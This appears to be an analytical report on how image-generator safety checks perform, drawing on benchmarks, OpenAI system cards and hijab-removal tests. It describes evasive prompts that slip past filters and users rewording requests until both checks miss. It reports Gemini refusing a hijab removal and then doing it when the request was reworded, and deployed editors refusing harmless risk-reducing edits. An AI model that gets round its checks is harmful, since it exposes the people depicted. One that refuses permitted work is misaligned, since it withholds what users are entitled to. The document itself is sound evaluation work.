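Human labellers have trouble with the same categories. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement among their labellers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.85 for both sexual content and violence, but 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate speech. A classifier can't learn a sharp boundary for stereotypes or hate speech from labels this inconsistent. All eight labellers had a Greek cultural background, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

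Classifiers also tend to score lower on unfamiliar pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker's F1 score for sexual content was 0.833 on real photographs and 0.727 on AI-generated pictures. Qu and colleagues found that painterly styles and grids of small pictures often caused the drop. In Li and colleagues' tests, MultiHeaded scored 0.942 on its developers' own dataset and 0.500 on UnsafeBench. PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues had trained on UnsafeBench, scored 0.810 on UnsafeBench and 0.500 on MultiHeaded's dataset.

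ImageGuard did better, scoring 0.779 for toxicity and 0.875 for privacy on its own test set, and between 0.683 and 0.704 on three outside datasets. GPT-4o scored 0.470 for toxicity and 0.356 for privacy on the ImageGuard test set. That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the models had to name the right category as well as spot the problem, and ImageGuard had been trained on those categories.

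GPT-4o did far better when it only had to separate violating pictures from benign ones. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, tested seven checks on 5,439 violating and 6,000 benign pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the violating pictures and wrongly blocked 2.9% of the benign ones. Four open classifiers caught 41.0% to 54.7% and wrongly blocked 4.1% to 6.4%. Microsoft's Azure moderation service caught 21.4% and OpenAI's free moderation model caught 4.0%, but neither wrongly blocked more than 0.3%.

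### Harm that the classifier never learned

That 4.0% is surprisingly low, given that *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service agreed with human labels on 89.2% of 400 generated pictures, compared with 59.0% for the Stable Diffusion checker. But agreement also counts safe pictures that were labelled correctly, so it can be much higher than recall, and the two tests may have included different kinds of harm.

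The model's list of categories probably explains part of the 4.0%. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model has 13 categories, and only six accept pictures: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. Hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors are text only. A picture of a Nazi rally with no visible violence therefore fits none of the image categories. The missing categories can't explain the whole figure, because Jin and colleagues also included plenty of sexual and violent material.

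Several companies' tools have this problem. In 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested OpenAI's service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma on their own labelled pictures. The tools were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed a lot and could not reliably flag hate speech or stereotypes.

Harm that depends on context, such as what a gesture means locally, is also easy to miss. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted generated pictures that they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of the pictures as safe. Its default categories were violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, so it may have missed some pictures because their harm fell outside these categories and others because it lacked context.

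An image classifier can miss a small harmful detail, much as a prompt classifier can miss one violent phrase in a long prompt. The CLIP encoder in the Stable Diffusion checker takes a picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 patches. If someone adds a hateful armband 60 pixels across to a family photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the armband shrinks to about 13 pixels, roughly the width of one patch. The encoder then summarises all 256 patches in a single vector, which may be almost the same as the vector for the original photograph.

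Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into parts and checking each one. The armband would then fill much more of the part that contains it, but each extra check adds another chance of error. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, a harmless picture divided into nine parts has a $1 - 0.99^9$, or 8.6%, chance of being wrongly blocked.

### Writing inside the picture

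Generators can now draw pages of legible text, and a classifier that looks for nudity or blood will find neither in a page of instructions. In one serious case, a bioweapons expert thought that Images 2.0 infographics might help a novice.

OpenAI responded by treating Images 2.0 as "high capability" in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the safety reasoning monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the monitor on a set of 772 images it had assembled in this risk category, and reports recall and precision comparable to those of its live text monitoring.

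This is less informative than it sounds, because OpenAI gives no figure for either measure. It also doesn't say whether the 772 included harmless images, such as ordinary biology diagrams. If they were all violating, precision would have been 100% regardless of how the monitor performed, so OpenAI must have used some harmless images, either in that set or elsewhere.

OpenAI adapted its written tests of biological and cyber capability for Images 2.5 by asking the model to draw a picture containing its work and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither of the two new generators reached the "high" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

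The most recent public test of checks on this kind of picture is *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which studies "functional visual harm", the risk from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. Its examples include diagrams of dangerous procedures, forged records, fake app screens and medical misinformation that looks official. The checks were tested on 500 generated pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 benign pictures of the same types. Every check in the table received only the picture.

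| Check | Recall | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, general policy | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, separate questions | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | 90.8% | 0.0% |

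The top five are dedicated safety models. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, so its flags carried almost no information. ImageGuard, which had done well on several datasets of more obvious harm, missed four out of five harmful pictures.

The last four rows show two general models, each tested in two ways. With the general policy, the model made one overall judgement. With separate questions, it considered each of five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each function, it checked three conditions: whether the picture had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the visual presentation supported it. A picture counted as unsafe if it met all three conditions for at least one function and the model found no context that made it harmless. The small Qwen model with separate questions beat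 GPT-5.4 with the general policy by about 18 points.

The gain would probably be smaller in a real service, because Zhu and colleagues wrote the questions around the same five functions they had used to create the test pictures. The false block rates of zero are also uncertain, because the test included only 200 benign pictures. A check that wrongly blocks about 1.5% of benign pictures would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a sample that small. At that rate, it would block about 15,000 of every million harmless diagrams, forms and posters.

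## The case for judging prompt and output together

A generated payslip might be a forgery or a sample for a bookkeeping course. A safety check can't reliably distinguish the two from the picture alone, but it often can when it also receives the request (for example, "make it look like I earn £4,000 a month, it's for my landlord").

A joint check is easy to confuse with a consistency check, since both compare a request with an output. A consistency check tests whether the picture shows what the user asked for, while a joint check tests whether the request and the picture together break the content policy. The forged payslip passes a consistency check because it shows what the user asked for, but a good joint check would block it.

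### Measuring whether the picture matches

The cheapest consistency check uses CLIP to compare the picture with the user's own prompt, much as the Stable Diffusion checker compares it with stored phrases. If $f_T$ turns the prompt $p$ into a vector and $f_I$ does the same for the picture $x$, their similarity is

$$s(p,x) = \frac{f_T(p)\cdot f_I(x)}{\lVert f_T(p)\rVert\,\lVert f_I(x)\rVert}$$

and the check flags the picture if $s$ falls below a threshold. One number for a whole picture hides a lot, though. "A nurse helping a policeman" and "a policeman helping a nurse" contain the same words, and CLIP tends to give them similar vectors, so a picture of one could score well against the other.

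The alternative is to have a vision-language model write a caption $c(x)$ for the picture and then compare two texts, using a sentence encoder $g$:

$$s_{\text{cap}}(p,x) = \cos\big(g(p),\, g(c(x))\big)$$

A moderator can read the caption to see why the check flagged an output. But the comparison covers only what the caption mentions. If the generator adds a hateful armband to a picnic scene and the caption is "a family having a picnic", the comparison will show no mismatch with the prompt.

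*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a prompt check that applies the logic of a consistency check without examining the picture. Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a language model trained on 10 million captions turns the vectors back into a sentence, and the system compares that sentence with the prompt. An ordinary prompt comes back almost unchanged. "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" scored 1.00 for similarity, and a view from a porch scored 0.90. An evasive prompt may look harmless or like gibberish to a reader, but its vectors must still encode the forbidden content for the generator to draw it. The decoded sentence therefore differs from the prompt, and the published examples of such prompts scored between 0.01 and 0.37. GuardT2I flags a prompt if the similarity is low or if the decoded sentence contains one of 25 listed words.

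Across six sets of evasive prompts, GuardT2I's average AUROC was 96.77%, compared with about 91% for OpenAI's moderation model at the time. (AUROC is the chance that a check ranks a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one.) Most of GuardT2I's performance came from the similarity comparison, which averaged 94.60% by itself on four of the sets, compared with 59.65% for the word list. However, with a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the evasive prompts, GuardT2I wrongly blocked 19.26% of harmless prompts on average, with rates from 0.35% to 41.67% depending on the set.

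The prompt checker's mistakes included passing a prompt that produced a fake news picture of Donald Trump and flagging harmless prompts that contained rare technical terms. Yang, Gao and colleagues suggest adding "Donald Trump" to the word list, which would presumably also block permitted pictures of him.

Some newer defences use similarity to keep a rewritten prompt close to the original, not to detect harm. *SafeGuider* (2025) removes words from prompts it classifies as unsafe to find a safe version whose vector still has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original's. *DiSCO* (2026) adds words to the end of a prompt to steer the generator toward safe pictures while aiming to keep the meaning close to the user's. In both systems, a mismatch means the picture may not be what the user asked for, whether or not it is dangerous.

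### Faithful pictures can be harmful

A picture can match the request or not, and it can be permitted or violating, which gives four combinations. These examples are invented.

| | Permitted picture | Violating picture |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the request | The user asks for a teddy bear in a party hat and gets one | The user asks for a photo of a real mayor taking a bribe and gets one |
| Doesn't match | The user asks for a cake with seven candles and gets five | The user asks for a quiet street at dusk and gets a bloody assault |

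A consistency check blocks the bottom row, while a content policy calls for blocking the right-hand column. The two overlap only in the bottom-right cell. The violent pictures from the June 2026 ChatGPT case belong there because the request had not described any violence. GuardT2I's Trump picture belongs in the top-right cell, so a consistency check would miss it even though the content policy calls for blocking it.

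Suppose a service makes 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are violating, and 80 of those show just what the user asked for. Another 5,000 are harmless but get some detail wrong. A consistency check that caught every mismatch would block 20 of the violating pictures and all 5,000 of these harmless ones, so 99.6% of its blocks would be mistakes. Better generators would get fewer details wrong, but they would also follow harmful requests more faithfully, so the check would catch an even smaller share of the violating pictures.

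Sometimes the harm is the mismatch between the request and the output. In a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two of them removed the hijab and filled in hair. The researcher wrote that users had not asked for this and had no way to prevent it. AI editing also smoothed away the visible signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition in a workplace photograph, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), and tests by BBC Wales found that several other tools erased visible differences too.

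A check on the prompt and the portrait could easily miss these changes, because the user asked for a professional headshot and got one. To catch them, the check would have to compare the portrait with the uploaded photograph. Even then, a single similarity score might not help, because nearly everything else in the picture could be unchanged.

### Contextual and intrinsic safety

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most useful distinction for joint checks. *Intrinsic safety* is the safety of the output by itself, and *contextual safety* is its safety given what the user was trying to do. For example, "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" is harmless by itself but dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment. The researchers judge every response in both ways in their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, which consists of 2,939 malicious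 requests for unified multimodal models. It covers seven tasks, including writing text, generating pictures, editing them and answering questions about them.

An automated judge, built on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, scores the responses in two steps:

$$I = E(q,c), \qquad y_{\text{ctx}} = F_{\text{ctx}}(I,r), \qquad y_{\text{int}} = F_{\text{int}}(r)$$

An extractor $E$ takes the category of harm $c$ and the request $q$, including any uploaded image, and writes a short summary $I$ of the unsafe intent. A detector $F$ then judges the response $r$ once with the summary and once without it. A response counts as safe only if it passes both judgements, and a refusal passes the one made with the summary.

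Because either judgement can fail a response, context can add reasons to fail it but never remove them. If the intrinsic judgement fails a picture for the blood on a surgeon's gloves, the picture fails even though the request was medical. That is reasonable for a benchmark made entirely of malicious requests, but the operators of a service would probably want context to count in a picture's favour too.

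To test the judge, three annotators labelled the same responses for both kinds of safety. On the 229 malicious edits, the judge's labels matched theirs 93.0% of the time when it was given the intent and 79.9% of the time when it was given only the image. These figures don't measure how often the edits were unsafe.

Human raters also had more trouble without context. Their chance-corrected agreement on intrinsic safety was 0.74 across all tasks but 0.63 for edits. An instruction to make someone look injured may change only a small patch of the image, and a person who hasn't read the instruction may not be able to tell a bruise from a shadow. So agreement on edits is lower partly because the question is unclear without the instruction, and a better image classifier might not help much.

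For pictures generated from text alone, knowing the intent barely changed how often the judge agreed with the humans, which was 92.3% of the time with context and 92.8% without it. This makes sense if most of the harm in that set was visible, such as nudity or gore. This evidence supports a joint check much more strongly for edits than for new pictures.

The judge also called more edits unsafe when it saw them in context (36.0%) than when it saw the image alone (17.8%). At least half of the edits that failed in context would therefore have passed if it had seen only the image.

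However, the test conditions made the judge's task easier than it would be in a live service. The judge received the category of harm with every request, and every request was malicious. A live check would have to determine whether a request had any unsafe intent, and a model told to summarise the unsafe intent of an innocent request may well describe intent that isn't there. Peng and colleagues left harmless requests out of the benchmark, so the rate at which the judge would wrongly block them is unknown.

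### The hijab test

On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a small test that shows how much can depend on the original picture. A reporter gave four AI assistants an AI-generated image of a woman wearing a hijab and asked them to remove it, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok removed it. Gemini first refused, on the grounds that it could not remove head coverings without the person's consent, but when asked to make the woman look more "western", it produced an image of her with her hair uncovered. Claude, which doesn't generate images, answered that it would not make the edit even if it could.

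ChatGPT and Grok both declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. It later acknowledged that exposing a hijab wearer's hair can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice.

The Guardian ran its test, which harmed no real woman, because of a case that did involve one. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) explains that Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, had posted a photograph of a Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Such edits were also common on Grok in January 2026. SmarterArticles reports that WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images and found that in about 5% of them, users had had Grok remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or add such clothing to her.

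The edited picture in the Guardian's test shows a woman with uncovered hair. Checking the output alone gives no reason to block the picture, because the harm exists only in relation to the original.

Whether a prompt check could catch an edit that removes a woman's hijab depends on the wording. "Remove her hijab" states the change, so a check that reads the instruction alongside the uploaded photo could catch it before generation starts. "Make her look more western" is vaguer. A generator could respond by changing her coat or placing her on a street in Chicago, so only the finished picture can show that the hijab is gone. To detect this, a joint check would have to read the prompt and compare the finished picture with the upload. OpenAI doesn't mention that comparison in its account of the Images 2.5 checks.

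A consistency check would also treat the same before-and-after pictures differently depending on the request. It could flag the headshot tools, whose users never asked them to remove the hijab, but it would approve the ChatGPT and Grok edits, which the reporter requested.

A joint check might still have allowed those two edits, because a check can enforce only the policy it is given, and the assistants seem to have applied a rule about exposed bodies that doesn't cover hair.

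### What deployed editors respond to

Commercial editing systems already receive both the picture and the instruction. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how much each one affects the decision to refuse. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three were meant to reduce risk, such as blurring sensitive details, and three were openly harmful. Because the wording was the same for every picture, any difference in refusals between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures themselves.

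| Picture | Instruction | Refused by Gemini | Refused by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

The instruction affected refusals far more than the picture did. When the instruction was harmful, an unsafe picture raised the refusal rate by less than half a percentage point. Particular words may have triggered some of the refusals. GPT refused every request with one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those with another, although a moderation model gave both instructions the same risk score.

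Sexual content was the main exception. GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Yang, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the many more years spent developing nudity classifiers.

The clearest argument for a joint check is that both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to tone down an unsafe picture. A check that examined only the upload would find the same violent or sexual content whatever edit was requested. Comparing the upload with the output could confirm that the result was milder and allow it.

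The results come from `gemini-2.5-flash-image` and `gpt-image-1-mini`, which are now old. Newer systems may balance the two inputs better. The test also counted refusals without examining the edited pictures, so some allowed requests may not have produced harmful images.

### Revising the prompt after looking at the picture

Checking the prompt and image together can also guide prompt rewriting. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that a rewriter working from text alone can pass a mild prompt that a particular generator turns into a harmful picture, or rewrite a prompt whose picture was already safe.

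Their system therefore first generates a picture from the user's prompt. A small vision-language model examines the original prompt and the latest picture, then either keeps the picture or writes a new prompt. The loop continues until the model keeps a picture or reaches a set number of rounds. The table shows the share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate across 50 risky prompts in each of six categories.

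| Generator | Text-only rewriter | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 37% | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 32% | 31% | 30% |

The improvement is small. Even after three rounds, which can mean generating four pictures, the classifiers still flagged about three in ten pictures, though some of those flags may be false alarms. These figures come from the first stage of training, in which the model learned from examples of good decisions by GPT-4.1.

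A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each picture $x$ made in response to the original prompt $p_0$:

$$R(p_0,x) = \big(1 - f_{\text{Q16}}(x)\big) + \beta\, s(p_0,x)$$

Here $f_{\text{Q16}}$ is the harm score from the image classifier Q16, $s$ is the CLIP similarity, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The model also gets a bonus for keeping a picture, which discourages needless rewriting.

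In Peng and colleagues' terms, the reward combines intrinsic safety with consistency and leaves out contextual safety. A convincing fake of the mayor taking a bribe could score well on both parts, because it contains nothing graphic and matches the prompt. The method is better suited to protecting users from unpleasant pictures they didn't ask for than to stopping a user who wants a harmful picture that looks ordinary.

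### Errors, cost and unclear intent

A joint check depends on a judge, and judges disagree. When Peng and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a much larger model from the same family, the share of edits judged unsafe in context rose from 36.0% to 42.3%. Across all seven tasks, it rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. They conclude that the smaller judge probably didn't make the models look safer than they were, and may have missed some risks. But the larger judge could also be too strict, and agreement between two related models can't settle which is right. (They had to leave out a few cases because the model provider's own content filter blocked them before the larger judge could return a verdict.)

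A judge that reads the request as well as the output can be misled by a plausible cover story, such as a claim that a forged payslip is for a training course. This seems a serious risk, given how strongly the wording of requests influenced the commercial editors.

A provider can limit the damage by running an intrinsic check separately and blocking the picture if either check flags it. This also blocks more permitted pictures by mistake. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of permitted pictures, the pair will block between 2% and 4%, depending on how often they wrongly block the same pictures.

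The judge also has more to read than an output check does, and large judges are expensive.

Unclear intent is harder to fix, because a better judge might not help. Brightening a violent photograph adds no violence, but it may make the picture more effective as propaganda. The person asking could be a propagandist or a newspaper's picture editor. Yang, Wu and colleagues accept that the right response depends on the setting and the provider's policy.

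The same is true of the hijab. The user might be the woman in the photograph, who wants to try out a hairstyle in private, or a stranger who wants to humiliate her. Gemini's first answer treated consent as absent, which protects the woman from the stranger but also stops her from editing her own picture.

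## What each check catches and what it wrongly blocks

Gemini's caution about the hijab protected one possible user but disadvantaged another, and any check involves a similar tradeoff. To judge whether a check is worth having, a provider needs to know how many violating pictures it stops and how many permitted ones it blocks by mistake. Providers publish much more about correct blocks than about mistaken ones.

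### Two layers scored on the same pictures

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives the most useful public count of catches. OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce violating pictures across all the categories of harm it tracks. In standard mode, an automated grader judged 685 of the resulting pictures to be violating.

Used separately, the image layer would have caught 598 of the 685 and the prompt layer 529. At least one layer caught 658, so the number that both caught follows by subtraction:

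$$598 + 529 - 658 = 469$$

In the thinking mode, the image layer caught 357 of 464 violating pictures and the prompt layer caught 222. At least one of them caught 406, so the two layers overlapped on 173.

| Violating pictures | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers caught | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
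| Neither caught | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

The two middle rows show what each layer adds to the other. In the standard mode, another 60 violating pictures would have reached users without the prompt layer, and another 129 without the image layer. In the thinking mode, the numbers are 49 and 184, a larger difference. The prompt layer is still useful, since in the standard mode it caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed.

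### Whether the layers miss the same pictures

Two checks help each other most when they fail on different pictures. If the two layers' misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses among $n$ violating pictures would be

$$n\,(1-r_{\text{image}})(1-r_{\text{prompt}})$$

where each $r$ is a layer's recall. In the standard mode the image layer missed 87 pictures and the prompt layer missed 156, which gives $87 \times 156 / 685$, or about 20. The actual number was 27. In the thinking mode the expected number is $107 \times 242 / 464$, or about 56, and the actual number was 58.

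The layers failed together a little more often than expected by chance in the standard mode, and about as often as expected in the thinking mode. The standard-mode excess is only weak evidence that the layers share a weakness, because independent layers would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in twenty.

This is closer to independence than one might expect, because a mix of easy and hard categories usually makes two layers miss more of the same pictures. Suppose a test has 100 nude pictures and 100 forged documents, and each layer misses 5 of the nudes and 45 of the forgeries. If the layers were independent within each category, both would miss about 20 of the same forgeries and almost none of the same nudes. But each layer misses 50 of the 200 pictures overall, so independence across the whole test would predict only 12 or 13 joint misses. OpenAI's layers show little of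 this effect. Perhaps the categories that were hard for one layer were not especially hard for the other, since some harms are easier to detect from the prompt's wording and others from the picture. That is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't break down each layer's catches by category.

Near-independence between the two checks' errors on a fixed set of prompts may not hold against a determined user. Someone who keeps rewording a request until a violating picture appears is searching for the cases that both checks miss.

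### How 96.1% and 99.1% can both be right

OpenAI reports that the standard mode had a combined recall of 96.1% and that 99.1% of its outputs were safe. Both figures count the same 27 failures, but with different denominators. Recall is 658 out of 685 violating pictures. The safe share is 3,085 out of all 3,112 pictures, including the 2,427 that the grader judged harmless. If $v$ is the share of prompts that produce a violating picture and $r$ is combined recall, then

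$$\text{safe share} = 1 - v(1-r)$$

For the standard mode, the safe share is $1 - 0.220 \times 0.039$, or 99.1%. If the generator produced a violating picture every time, the safe share with the same checks would be 96.1%.

The formula also gives the result for fewer checks, assuming that the generator would have made the same pictures.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate, standard mode | Attack success rate, thinking mode |
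|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

### What thinking mode changed

OpenAI says the figure fell from 22.0% to 6.7% because it trained the thinking mode to make harmful requests safe. For example, a request for a graphic stabbing might produce a tense scene in which nobody has been hurt.

Because there were so few violating pictures to score, OpenAI reran the same prompts until it had 6,944 attempts. The table below scales the thinking-mode counts down to 3,112 attempts so that the modes can be compared.

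| Violating pictures per 3,112 attempts | Standard mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers caught | 469 | 78 | −83% |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 82 | −36% |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 22 | −63% |
| Neither caught | 27 | 26 | −4% |
| Total | 685 | 208 | −70% |

The thinking mode made 477 fewer violating pictures, but only one fewer got past both layers, so nearly all the improvement was in pictures the checks would have stopped anyway. The counts in the "neither" row are small, so the true numbers could easily be a third higher or lower, but the contrast with the top row is much too big to be noise.

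A plausible reason is that the model softens the most blatant requests, which the checks would probably also catch. The violating pictures that remain are then the subtler ones. This would explain why combined recall fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, and why the prompt layer's recall fell furthest, from 77.2% to 47.8%, even if the checks themselves became no worse.

The safer generator still has advantages that the final score doesn't measure. If someone bypassed both layers, the thinking mode would show violating pictures about a third as often as the standard mode. Users also get a picture instead of an error message, which matters most when the request was permitted.

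Other companies' generators differ in the same way. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes Google's image model, Nano Banana Pro, as quietly changing prompts to produce safer pictures. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 instead blocks requests, and when its filters fail, it tends to produce highly toxic or disturbing pictures. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both did poorly on violence, so quietly changing prompts is not a complete solution.

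### What the Images 2.0 test leaves out

OpenAI stresses that the prompts were all adversarial, so 22.0% is not an estimate of how often ordinary requests produce violating pictures. Recall in ordinary use could also differ from 96.1%, because the violating pictures might be more or less blatant than those in the test.

Taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces the automated grader's random errors, but not errors it makes consistently on some kinds of picture. Suppose 2% of the 2,427 pictures it called safe were actually violating. If the layers caught none of those 49 pictures, the attack success rate would rise from 0.9% to 2.4%. The grader and the image layer may well miss the same kinds of picture, since both apply OpenAI's policies.

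A larger gap is that OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 harmless pictures the layers would also have blocked. A check that blocked every picture would score 100% on both recall and the safe share. Even a false block rate from these pictures would be a poor estimate of how often the layers block ordinary requests, such as one for a birthday card, because the pictures came from adversarial prompts.

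### The Images 2.5 results

In the September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI no longer separates the layers. Each test prompt has one of three outcomes: the generator made a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or the user would have seen a violating picture. These are the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
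| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Overall | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The checks block much more in some categories than in others. Only about one in ten sexual prompts produced a safe picture, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. Around nine in ten hate and political prompts produced a safe picture, so there was much less to block. Wrongdoing prompts had the highest share of violating pictures shown, though most of them produced safe ones.

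The share of violating pictures shown was 1.41% for the other new generator, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and 1.64% for Images 2.0, which OpenAI retested as a baseline. In April, Images 2.0 had scored 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise, but a new set of prompts or a stricter grader could easily account for it, so comparisons between the two cards are unreliable.

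Even within the September test, the apparent improvement from 1.64% to 1.09% could be chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models had different outcomes, and found no statistically significant difference in violating pictures shown, overall or in any category. The samples were too small to establish one. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but the sexual-content percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, in which Sunburst showed one violating picture and Images 2.0 four. If three prompts failed only on the older model and none only on the newer one, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in four. The extremism percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, so the drop from 2.56% to zero would amount to one picture.

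The share of safe pictures did rise significantly overall for both new generators, while the share of blocks fell. As with the thinking mode, the better generators seem mostly to have given the checks less to block.

### Harm that depends on where the viewer lives

All these results count only what OpenAI's grader recognises as harmful. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures that look ordinary in most of the world but are offensive in one region, such as those showing an insulting gesture or a political code.

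The team began with documented symbols and practices from six regions, each backed by at least two independent sources. Two student researchers for each region, at least one a native speaker, had to agree that an item was harmful there. A language model then wrote everyday scenes around each item, and a verification step rejected scenes that gave the meaning away or looked harmful to outsiders. A native speaker reviewed every prompt the team kept. The benchmark has 10,709 of these prompts and 2,648 control prompts whose harm is clear without local knowledge.

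Jang and colleagues measured the effect of local knowledge by having a language model score each prompt from 0 to 10 for a named type of harm. The model scored each prompt once with no cultural background and once for each region while playing an anthropologist with notes on that region's history and norms. The culture-specific prompts averaged 7.74 with the relevant region's notes and 6.92 without any. For the controls, the two averages differed by 0.02.

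To test whether the anthropologist role simply made the model more suspicious, the researchers kept the role and changed the notes for the East Asian prompts. The average score was 7.67 with notes on East Asia, 7.45 with no notes and 7.16 with notes on Europe, so the increase depended on having the right knowledge. Results for other models were less clear. GPT-5.5 scored the East Asian prompts 0.58 points higher with cultural background, but it also scored the controls 0.25 points higher.

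The model was told which type of harm to look for, and a filter in a live service usually isn't, so the high score of 6.92 and the small gap of 0.82 points may not carry over to live filters. When Jang and colleagues sent a subset of the culture-specific prompts through five image generators with their own text and image filters, 96.3% got past both filters. Prompts that other researchers had optimised to evade filters got through between 0.6% and 55.2% of the time.

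The 96.3% figure isn't an attack success rate, because a prompt can pass both filters without the generator drawing the offensive detail correctly. It also doesn't isolate the effect of culture, since a filter that catches very little of anything would produce a similar number. And it doesn't show that the text and image filters share a weakness, because two independent filters that each passed 98% of the prompts would together pass about 96%.

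A separate set of moderation tools blocked 78% of the privacy prompts but only 37% of the religious ones. Jang and colleagues explain that the tools rely on telltale wording, so they miss prompts that express the harm through a symbol. Adding another check with the same general knowledge would therefore block few more of the religious prompts.

Local knowledge can also prevent wrongful blocks. On an older set of harmful prompts, the judge without cultural background gave health advice an average harm score of 6.8, while three regional judges gave it between 3.2 and 4.1. If a provider blocks a gesture everywhere because it is obscene in one country, people elsewhere lose harmless pictures. The provider could instead vary its policy by market, but it would then have to guess where each picture will end up.

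CuRSE-Bench itself covers only part of the problem. All its prompts are in English, and it leaves out Africa, Central Asia and Oceania.

### Recall that differs between groups

High average recall can also hide that a check protects one group of people badly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material. Unusually for the field, OpenAI published the classifier's performance by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown.

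*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If a tenth of the images in a test had the lower recall and the rest had a recall of 88%, the average would still be about 85%, which would not reveal the gap.

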